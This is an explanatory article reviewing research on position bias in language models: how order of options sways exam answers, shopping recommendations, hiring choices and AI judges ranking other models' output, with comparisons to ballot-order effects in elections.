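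After two-option training, both models gave A and B far too often, probably because no answer from C to J ever earned a reward during that training. After ten-option training, their answers were close to even, and the original models fell in between. On the ten-option test, the Llama model scored 52.4% after two-option training and 58.6% after ten-option training, though the uneven answers may not explain all of that gap. The letters always followed the order of the list, so the experiment can't separate position bias from label bias.

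Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Li and colleagues added five solved questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap fell slightly for GPT-5.2.

Models also favour certain positions when they write questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write multiple-choice questions and mark the correct answers. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of them used D too rarely. When the researchers removed the option letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position.

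While a model was still writing a multiple-choice question, Tang and colleagues could partly predict from its internal numbers where it would put the correct answer. By changing those numbers in a small Llama model, they moved up to 22% of correct answers from A to B. So the preference exists before the model has written any options. It is less clear whether the preference also affects how the model chooses. Llama 3.1 8B also favoured A in Ovcharov's test with hidden questions, but a match in one model doesn't establish a common cause.

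Another possible cause is that people often put the best option first, as in product rankings, search results and lists of recommendations. A model trained on these might learn to treat an early position as a sign of quality. This remains a hypothesis, and primacy doesn't require ranked lists, since the networks that Wu and colleagues trained favoured early items without being trained on any. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model on the same text, but shuffling the ranked lists for one of them. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* makes the related suggestion that models favour low numbers as labels because they are more common in text than high ones.

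### When the question comes

People can give more weight to early or late evidence depending on whether they revise their opinion as they go or form it only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that this timing produces opposite biases in language models and people, and that newer models are more biased than their predecessors.

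Li and colleagues found the opposite trend with size: the largest models depended least on the position of the correct answer. Both results can be true because the tasks differed. Li and colleagues used exam questions, where strong models' high scores can hide a bias, while Cekinmez and colleagues studied judgments based on a sequence of evidence.

Timing could matter to a model partly because of the causal mask, which lets the model use only earlier tokens when it processes each token. The model can therefore use the customer's question while processing the product descriptions only if the question comes first. A person who hears the question last can think back over the evidence with it in mind, but a model can't revise what it computed for earlier tokens. It is unknown whether this explains the opposite biases.

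### Do the explanations for voters apply?

Satisficing, the idea that voters stop at the first acceptable name, can't literally explain a model's immediate answer. The model processes every name before it produces a word, so settling for the first acceptable one saves no computation. Fatigue can't explain it either, because the network does at least as much work on the last name as on the first.

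Written reasoning could still lead a model to satisfice. It might discuss Cohen, find nothing wrong and choose Cohen without discussing the others. An agent that opens product pages one at a time could satisfice in the full sense, since each page takes time and money to open and the agent may never see the later ones.

Prompting a model to reason before it chooses can reduce or increase position bias. Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias in most models. The gap for Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell by two-thirds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that asking for an explanation before the choice increased position bias in three of four small models. In one of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In the fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the bias changed direction.

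The results may disagree because the tasks differ. Reasoning can lead a model to the right answer to an exam question, but a choice that depends on one's attitude to risk may have no right answer. Reasoning also made the small models' choices more consistent, which could enlarge the estimated order effect, as a lower temperature does. But greater consistency wouldn't explain the reversal in Qwen. Neither result shows whether the models stopped at the first acceptable option.

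If voters in California's two-seat races were satisficing, the first and second candidates should have done equally well, but they didn't. A similar multi-seat test would help explain why models favour a position. It would ask a model for the best two of five products, in many random orders, and count how often it picks each position. The experiments described here instead ask for a single answer or, in Salvatore and colleagues' study, the whole list. The models in that study recalled nearly every item but usually began with the first, so a model could recall all the options equally well and still put the first-listed one at the top of its reply.

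In confirmatory search, voters may think of more reasons to support names listed early. A model that writes out its reasoning may likewise produce more arguments for the option it discusses first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* suggests that written reasoning may justify a position bias instead of removing it, though its figures show only the final choices. When a model answers without written reasoning, the nearest equivalent is that some parts of the prompt influence the answer more than others, which results from the network's design and involves no search for reasons.

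Memory explains little of a model's order bias when the list is short, because the model reads the options in order but can still draw on all of them when it answers, like a voter with a printed ballot. The closest parallel may be with voters who took the order as a clue to a candidate's party, if models have learned that lists put the best option first. Nothing inside a model corresponds to campaigns reacting to the draw for ballot positions, though companies whose products a model compares could react to its order bias.

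Similar choices by people and models can therefore have different causes, and their choices sometimes differ. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models favoured early or late options depending on how good the options were, and sometimes favoured the middle one. The researchers know of neither pattern in people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which studied other cognitive biases, found that models mostly moved in the opposite direction from people.

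### Why models lean in different directions

Language models favour different positions, even though most share causal masks, residual connections and some form of position encoding. This suggests that these shared features alone don't determine position bias. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the last option in Ovcharov's test, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured A. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also found that the balance between early and late advantages varied from model to model, among both transformers and state-space models.

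Some of the variation could still come from the architecture. Models differ in their number of layers, their position encodings and how much information each layer preserves. But training also affects how much information each layer preserves, and Guo and colleagues substantially changed two models' answers without altering their design. Tang and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to favour the same positions. Either cause could explain this, because related models usually share much of their design and training data.

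The theories also predict how much influence a description has, not whether the model will prefer the product. If the first description has the most influence, both the strengths and the flaws it mentions will count for more. This could help the first product when all the products are good and hurt it when they are all poor. That might be why the direction of the bias in *Fragile Preferences* changed with the quality of the options, although nobody has shown that influence inside the network causes the change.

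Most plausibly, architecture makes some positions more influential, while training and the prompt largely determine which options benefit. The direction of the bias can reverse even within one model, as it did when Qwen 3 8B was asked to write out its reasoning. A bias measured in one model with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model with another prompt, let alone to a different model.

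## Recommendations: when order breaks a tie and when it overrides merit

If a model uses order only to choose between equally good options, the user loses nothing, although the bias is still unfair to whoever is listed second. If order leads the model to a worse option, the user loses too. Experiments have found both. In a simple choice between two products, a price difference of about 1–3% outweighs being listed first for models that respond to price. Order has much more influence on some small models, and on choices where a model has little else to base the choice on.

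### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a shopping assistant compares two pairs of headphones and recommends whichever is listed first. It may have no preference between them, or it may slightly prefer one but be influenced more by the order. Swapping the order once won't show which is true, because the recommendation flips in both cases.

*Fragile Preferences* separates them by raising the temperature, which lets more chance into the choice. Let $P_T(a)$ be the share of choices that go to option $a$ at temperature $T$, when the model sees $a$ and $b$ equally often in each order. The definitions are:

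| Preference for $a$ over $b$ | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | $P_0(a) \approx 1$ | $P_1(a) > 0.5$ |
| Fragile | $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ | $P_1(a) > 0.5$ |
| Indifferent | $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ | $P_1(a) = 0.5$ |

At a temperature of zero, a share of 0.5 means the model keeps picking the same position. This can hide a fragile preference, as an example from Yin and colleagues shows. Suppose a model values $a$ at 5 and $b$ at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At a temperature of zero, the first option always wins. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first option's value, $a$ wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and $b$ wins 87.5% when it comes first. Over both orders, $b$ gets 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the preference for $b$.

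The regression used to measure position bias gives the same classes. In the earlier headphones example, one pair's advantage in appeal (0.32) was smaller than the bonus for first place (0.52). That preference is fragile, because under greedy decoding the model would always pick whichever pair came first. If the advantage were larger than the bonus, the preference would be robust.

A model is indifferent between two options only if it rates them exactly equally, which must be rare. A pair that looks indifferent may just need more repetitions to show a preference. The size of the bonus an option gets from its position therefore matters more than whether the pair is labeled indifferent. Under greedy decoding, order can't make a model choose an option that it rates lower by more than that bonus.

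Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, small models that are now several generations old. The models chose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. At a temperature of zero, they picked the same position at least 98% of the time for all 12 pairs of colours. In 600 comparisons of each pair at a temperature of 1, eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 résumé pairs showed a significant preference.

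Llama, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time at the higher temperature. At a temperature of zero, it recommended burgundy whenever burgundy came second. Order therefore overrode a preference that the model showed clearly when its output was more random.

However, "inferior" here means only that the model picks the option less often, and nobody has shown that burgundy is worse for a child's room. Most of the preferences were also slight, with the favoured option getting 53–57% of the choices. The researchers chose pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the experiment shows that order can override a preference but not how often it does in ordinary use.

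### Strong options and weak options

The résumé experiment also found that the favoured position depends on the candidates' quality. GPT-4o mini wrote résumés at four levels of quality for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents, and each comparison paired two résumés of the same level. The table shows the share of choices that went to the first résumé at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
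|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first of two excellent candidates and the second of two weak ones, but they switched at different levels of candidate quality. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, showed the same pattern with colours, picking the first colour 91% of the time in the most suitable group and 2% in the least suitable.

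An average across all candidates would therefore hide much of the bias, and an employer couldn't correct for it by taking a fixed number of points off the first candidate's score.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard from its training. Options above the standard would look better than they are, which would favour the first one, and options below it would look worse. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why, with three options, two of the models sometimes favoured the middle one. GPT-4o mini chose the middle résumé 82–92% of the time at every quality level except the best, where it usually chose the first. Llama didn't favour the middle, and with one set of colours, at a temperature of zero, it split its choices evenly between the first and last. California's local elections are closer to Llama's pattern, since candidates in the middle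 of the ballot lose the most.

### Order and gender in hiring

Gender gives a sense of how large these effects are, because researchers and companies already watch for it. When Yin and colleagues paired a man's résumé with a woman's, the three models chose the woman in about 55–61% of cases, averaged over the four quality levels. They chose the résumé in the favoured position in 84–93% of cases. (The main text of the paper gives 72.3% for Llama, but the detailed results support the 86.5% given in its appendix.)

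In one exception, Claude 3 Haiku chose the woman 71% of the time and the first candidate only 55% among the best résumés. It also favoured particular names, picking Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons.

Rozado (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, giving 22 models job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two CVs for the same profession. Each pair of CVs had one man's name and one woman's, and appeared twice with the names swapped. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. All but one of the models significantly favoured the first candidate, and the exception, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, favoured the second.

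The CVs in the two positions came from the same pool, so neither position should have had better candidates on average. In that case, a share of 63.5% implies that reversing the order would change at least 27% of choices. Labels had less influence. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and showed each candidate in both positions, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time.

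This experiment can't show whether order overrode merit, because the CVs were closely matched and most of the affected choices could have been near-ties. But as Rozado points out, the candidates left at the end of a search are often all well qualified. Even a bias that only breaks ties can then decide who gets the job.

Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) extends the comparison to 20 models and decisions such as who should get a mortgage, a promotion or a donated organ. The models chose the first person 57.2% of the time. When the decision was unfavourable, such as whom to lay off or evict, order had much less effect or none. Models may judge such cases more carefully, or opposite biases in different models or scenarios may cancel out in the average, as the résumé results show can easily happen.

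### When the model has less to go on

If order mainly breaks ties, its influence should grow as a model has fewer other reasons to prefer one option. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested this in three steps with 7,609 questions in Italian. In the first step, five models were given a passage containing the answer and chose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The second step removed the passage. The third replaced both options with irrelevant answers, so neither was right.

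The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose an answer when it came first than when it came second. That answer is the correct one in the first two steps and an irrelevant one in the third. A negative number means that the model chose the answer more often when it came second.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Both answers irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
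| Gemma 3 12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 |

The bias grew at each step in every model, whichever position it favoured. Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three steps without a numerical scale of uncertainty can't show the shape of a curve. Some of the numbers also reflect unusable replies. Without the passage, Llama gave no valid answer to 7% of the questions when the correct answer came first and 27% when it came second. That difference accounts for about 20 of its 37 points.

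A large gap may not mean the model lost accuracy, since a model that knows nothing about a question will be right half the time, averaged over both orders, however biased it is. Order lowers accuracy only when the model has some useful knowledge and position outweighs it. The second step probably contains both kinds of question, and the gaps can't be used to tell them apart.

Elections show a similar pattern, with larger ballot order effects in primaries and obscure local races, where voters have less to guide them. When an effect appears, voters nearly always favour the first name, whereas in the third step of the Italian experiment, three models leaned towards the first option and two towards the second.

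The kind of material matters as well as the amount of information. Labruna and colleagues also gave the models pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had persuaded the original poster, and the models had to identify it without seeing the original post. All five did better when the persuasive reply came second. Gemma's accuracy was 82.3% when it came second and 30.2% when it came first. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online debates that later arguments tend to answer earlier ones. If so, the models were using order as a clue, like the voters in North Carolina who used it to guess a judge's party.

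Models seem to favour earlier options more as lists get longer. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the average position they picked moved towards the start, although the correct answers were evenly spread through the list. The trend persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering of the options, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it.

### What first place is worth

Measuring how much the user loses requires comparing the effect of position with the effect of something the user cares about, such as quality or price. Counting how often the first option wins doesn't show this loss.

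*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) measured how much each factor contributed to models' product rankings across 14,395 trials. Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. This suggests that merit usually matters more than position, but the percentages depend on the products tested. If the products all had similar ratings and prices, those factors would explain less of the variation and position would explain more.

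In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels, and randomised each hotel's position separately from its price, guest rating and other features. On average, being listed first was worth about $12 a night, or roughly a tenth of a full step in guest rating. In one model the advantage was about ten times as large. The models didn't mention list position when they explained their choices, so a traveller couldn't tell from the explanation that it mattered.

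Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used a more direct method called price-equivalent auditing. A model sees two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but one has an advantage, such as a sentence about its popularity. The researchers then raise that product's price in steps. If $S(g)$ is the share of choices that go to it when it costs $g$ per cent more than its rival, the advantage is worth the premium $g^*$ at which

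$$S(g^*) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The researchers counterbalance both the order of the products and which of them carries the advantage.

The method can separate advantages that look equally strong at equal prices. GPT-4o, the study's main model, then almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whether that sentence called it a best-seller or merely mentioned a serial number on its housing. But the best-seller claim was worth 12.9% of the price, while the serial number was worth 2.0%.

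Across all the headphone tests of such sentences, GPT-4o picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. To measure the value of first place alone, the researchers removed the sentences and raised the price of the first of two identical products. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose the product that cost 10% more, averaged over both positions.

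| Model | Value of first place | Chose the dearer product at +10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 35% |
| Nova Micro | Over 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 50% |

When the prices were equal, every model chose the first product almost every time, but the saving needed to cancel this bias varied widely. For headphones that cost $100, it would be about $1 for GPT-4o, about $14 for GPT-4o mini, and more than $80 for the two models at the bottom of the table.

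The dollar value of first place is the effect of position divided by the model's sensitivity to price. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely react to price, so their high values don't show that position affects them unusually strongly. Whatever the cause, a customer can still end up paying $80 more for the same headphones.

The exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-4o's figure is a linear interpolation between equal prices and a 2% gap, so its true value could be anywhere in that range. The study used only six pairs of headphones, and the 95% interval for Claude Haiku runs from 1.2% to 11.0%. Most of the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the three with the highest values are all small, so newer models may do better, but this study didn't test them.

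Its other results suggest that first place can be worth more than 1–3% even to a model that responds strongly to price. With identical products, moving from second place to first was worth about two percentage points of price to GPT-4o, since a product could cost 1% more in first place but had to cost 1% less in second. A product with the best-seller claim could cost 16.2% more than its rival in first place and 10.1% more in second, a difference of about six points. Buecheler and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was less sensitive to price when one product carried such a claim. These claims are common on real product pages, and lower price sensitivity would make position more valuable.

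The effect was even stronger when a model was given a screenshot of the two products side by side. It chose the first one every time when prices were equal, and in 78% of trials when one product cost 30% more. The more expensive product came first in half of the unequal-price trials. Even if the model always chose the first product when it was cheaper, it must have chosen it at least 56% of the time when it was more expensive, so being first usually outweighed a 30% price difference.

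Tie-breaking and distortion therefore differ mainly in degree. A model that treats two products as tied costs its user very little if their prices differ by 1%, but makes a worse choice by any ordinary standard if they differ by 30%. Price is also one of the easiest qualities to compare. The judgement of two candidates or the comfort of two chairs is much harder to compare, so a model may treat quite large differences as ties.

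The loss to the seller listed second doesn't shrink in the same way. When two sellers offer the same headphones at the same price, a model like GPT-4o will send nearly every sale to whichever is listed first. This advantage may also grow when models see one another's recommendations. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models favoured songs listed early much less than people did. But it warns that even a small bias could lead a group of agents to settle on whatever happened to top the list early on.

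## AI systems as judges of other AI output

A judge model often changes its verdict on two answers when someone swaps their order. On standard benchmarks, the best judges tested in 2026 do this in about 2–4% of comparisons. When the answers are nearly identical, even the steadiest judges in one large test did so in about a quarter of comparisons. This order bias distorts a ranking mainly when some systems' answers appear more often than others' in the position the judge favours. Some judges that rarely change their verdicts still often prefer the wrong answer in both orders.

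### What judge models decide

Developers use judge models where human raters would be too slow or expensive. For a leaderboard, a judge compares two systems' answers to the same questions, and the leaderboard scores each system based on its wins. In training, a judge can pick the better of two answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the winner.

Companies also use judges to test their own products. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, mention hundreds of documented deployments, including one at the delivery company DoorDash that evaluates search results. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare versions of a system that looks up documents before it answers. The paper counted a comparison as a tie if the verdict depended on presentation order.

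Two papers from 2023 were the first well-known reports of position bias in judges: *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, by Peiyi Wang and colleagues. The models in these studies are now several generations old, but researchers still use MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with verdicts from human experts.

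### How a preferred slot distorts a ranking

Suppose two systems are equally good, and the judge picks whichever answer comes second 60% of the time. If each system appears second in half of the comparisons, the bias cancels out. If one of them appears second in 80%, it wins

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

of the comparisons and ranks above its equal. More comparisons with the same imbalance would only make the false lead look more certain.

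*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4, as the judge in MT-Bench, favoured the second answer. Anthropic's claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while Meta's llama-13b mostly appeared first. This gave claude-v1 an advantage, like that of a candidate who gets the best ballot position in most districts even though the names are rotated.

RewardBench, another common benchmark, contains 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. According to Norman and colleagues, a standard program for loading the pairs always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. The researchers avoided this by randomising the order of each pair.

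In training, the effect of order bias should also depend on how the developers arrange the answers. If they shuffle each pair, a biased judge will reward some worse answers but won't consistently favour one source. If one source's answers always come second, a judge that favours the second answer will push training towards that source's style, whether or not it is better.

### What the 2026 audits found

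Norman and colleagues ran the largest audit, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether a judge favoured the first or second answer.

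The exact figures need some caution. Since only changed verdicts can make the two slots' shares uneven, a judge that never declares a tie must satisfy

$$\left|\,\text{first slot's share} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| \le \frac{\text{flip rate}}{2}$$

Qwen 3 8B had a flip rate of 18.9%, so its bias should be at most about 0.095, but the published figure is twice that. Gemini 2.5 Flash's published bias of 0.125 is also about twice the maximum implied by its flip rate of 12.2%. The published figures may be the gap between the two slots' shares instead of the distance from one half, or ties may have distorted them.

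Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, tested whether three AI judges favored the summary shown first or second. They had each judge compare pairs of summaries in both orders, and estimated its bias separately from the merit of the summaries. The last column of the table converts those estimates into the chance of picking the first of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

| Judge | Pairs where the first slot won both times | Pairs where the second slot won both times | Chance of picking the first of two equal summaries |
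|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 1% |

As a judge of paired summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral between the two positions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second summary when position determined its choice. But in Buecheler and colleagues' shopping experiment, Haiku nearly always chose the first of two identical pairs of headphones. A model can therefore favour one position as a judge and the opposite position as a shopping assistant.

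Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the most closely matched answers, in *LLMAdBench*. They took 258 chatbot conversations and inserted the same advertisement into the reply in one of four places. A judge compared two versions of the reply on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which it preferred overall, and could declare a tie.

Across eight AI judges, an average of 31.4% of verdicts changed when the two versions swapped places. The rate ranged from 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 44.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the judges tended to choose the version shown second, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tended to choose the first.

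Excluding ties, human annotators chose the first version in about 51% of their verdicts, so they showed almost no overall preference for either position. But each verdict covers only one order, so it is unknown how often they would have chosen differently if the order were swapped.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on much longer texts. When judging pairs of creative writing samples averaging about 3,500 tokens each, GPT-4o mini picked the same position both before and after the samples were swapped 78.7% of the time. Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so only 10.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was almost neutral on summaries, did so 62.0% of the time.

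### Why the figures can't be compared directly

These audits measure different things, so the same judge can look very biased in one and hardly biased in another. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, the second slot both times in 10, and the first slot both times in 4. In the other 16, it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. Those 16 wins are split evenly between the two slots.

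| Measure | Result for this judge |
|---|---|
| Verdicts that change after a swap, including changes to or from a tie (Ai and colleagues) | 30% |
| Pairs where the same slot wins both times (Chen and colleagues) | 14% |
| Second slot's share of those pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% |
| Distance of the first slot's share of wins from one half, without ties (Norman and colleagues) | 0.033 |

GPT-5.4 changed many verdicts when the two versions swapped places, even though it had almost no overall lean toward either position. When Ai and colleagues asked which version was better overall, it picked the first in about 49% of its verdicts, ignoring ties. Swapping the order changed its verdict in 13% of comparisons where a label marked the advertisement as sponsored, and in 23% where there was no label. When asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click, it changed about half of its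 verdicts.

The two DeepSeek-V4-Flash results are compatible. The 62.0% is a share of all the writing pairs, regardless of which slot won, while the near-neutral result on summaries is about which slot the model favored. The texts were also different. Some of the changed verdicts in any of these tests may be due to chance.

The choice of material matters at least as much as the choice of measure. JudgeBench, the second benchmark in the table below, consists of problems with one objectively correct answer, in areas such as mathematics and coding.

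| Judge | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench | Changed verdicts, advertisement placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

Gemini and Claude appear far more consistent than GPT-5.4 on the two benchmarks but slightly less consistent than it on advertisement placement. The treatment of ties could explain part of the increase in inconsistency, but the versions in the advertisement test also differed only in where one short passage appeared.

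### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that position bias mostly affects pairs of similar quality, where a changed verdict does little harm to a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

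If the strengths of two texts differ by 0.1, the better text should win about 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is only weak evidence against the ranking. If the strengths differ by 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and the same verdict is strong evidence against it.

To test this, Brocai and Becker asked six small AI judges to compare 200 school texts by how easy they were to read, and 200 student essays by quality. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then compared the judges' rankings with human ratings. The table shows the results for three of the judges. A correlation of 1 would mean the judge ranked the texts in the same order as the human raters.

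| Task and judge | Changed verdicts, closest quarter of pairs | Changed verdicts, most distant quarter | Changed verdicts that favoured the first text | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease, GPT-5.4 nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 0.69 |
| Reading ease, GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 0.83 |
| Reading ease, Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Essays, GPT-5.4 nano | 26% | 15% | 21% | 0.68 |
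| Essays, GPT-5.4 mini | 38% | 16% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Essays, Gemma 3 4B | 81% | 47% | 100% | 0.67 |

All the judges changed their verdicts much more often on close pairs. On reading ease, GPT-5.4 nano and mini changed about the same number of verdicts. Nearly all of mini's changes favoured one position, but its ranking was still much closer to the teachers' ranking than nano's was. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, changed 78% of its verdicts and still ranked the texts about as well as nano. GPT-5.4 mini also switched from favouring the first text to favouring the second between the two tasks.

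Across the six judges and two tasks, steadiness on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking quality (0.90). Steadiness on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but with only 12 data points, this is weak evidence that overall steadiness doesn't matter. The judges were also all small models, and the texts all came from schools.

The argument also depends on showing each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, so the bias mostly cancelled out. If they had shown each pair in only one order, those verdicts would have gone to whichever text was in the favoured slot, as happened with claude-v1 in MT-Bench.

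Close pairs matter more when the ranked systems are close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard. Brocai and Becker acknowledge this. Ballot order likewise changes the winner only in close races.

A pair's difficulty also depends on the judge. On average, the judges in Norman and colleagues' audit changed 9.9% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A judge that can find the mistake in one proof has a clear reason to choose the other, while a weaker judge may find both equally convincing.

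*FiRE* (2026) found that AI judges comparing machine translations agreed less with people on difficult pairs, and that sensitivity to order was only part of the reason. It describes difficulty and position bias as partly separate problems.

Judges may also pick a winner when they see almost no difference in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models pairs of answers to 29 questions. When the models scored each answer separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Each model then compared every pair 50 times, with the order of the answers shuffled each time. For eight of the 29 questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict.

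Those changes could come from order or from chance. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the questions, but this result is hard to interpret because "A" could mean two things. If it means the first slot, a fair judge would pick it about half the time and look unstable on the paper's measure. If it means a particular answer, the result shows a preference for that answer, not for a position.

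### How a consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it is given the same prompt. Norman and colleagues found a less extreme case in Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest score of the 21 judges for repeating its own verdicts (0.992 out of 1) and also the largest position bias.

Passing a swap test doesn't make a judge right either. It may prefer confident language or a familiar style, and these stay with the answer when it moves. Chen and colleagues' results on creative writing show how common such errors can be. They averaged each judge's accuracy over both orders, using human preferences as the standard. A changed verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so

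$$\text{right in both orders} = \text{accuracy} - \frac{\text{changed verdicts}}{2}$$

The table applies this to four of their judges, assuming that ties and unusable replies were rare.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 51% | 39% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 30% | 24% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 27% | 11% | 62% |
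| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 12% | 10% | 79% |

Kimi-K2.6 was by far the most consistent of the four judges when the order was swapped, but it was slightly less accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Kimi gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the human choice about 57% of the time, compared with 72% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was probably consistent mainly on the easier pairs. Removing Kimi's position bias would barely improve its verdicts, because most of its disagreements with people are unrelated to order.

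Norman and colleagues' audit also shows that a less biased judge is not always more accurate. They measured agreement with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5.4 mini had a small position bias on MT-Bench (0.013) but the lowest kappa of all the judges (0.376), while DeepSeek V3.2 had a much larger bias (0.094) and the third-highest kappa (0.486). A low bias score is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge unless its verdicts also match correct answers or human choices.

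### Reasoning and the newest judges

Li and colleagues found that written reasoning made models almost immune to position bias on exam questions, but the evidence for judges is mixed. *FiRE* found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally steadier judges of translations. But in Chen and colleagues' test, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the share of pairs where it chose the same slot regardless of order from 16.0% to 21.3% for creative writing, and from 21.1% to 37.8% for medical reviews.

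Norman and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less position bias than small, cheap models but still have some. However, to keep the judges comparable, they switched off or limited written reasoning in most of the models that had it. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were among the four most biased judges. The audit therefore can't show how much reasoning reduces position bias.

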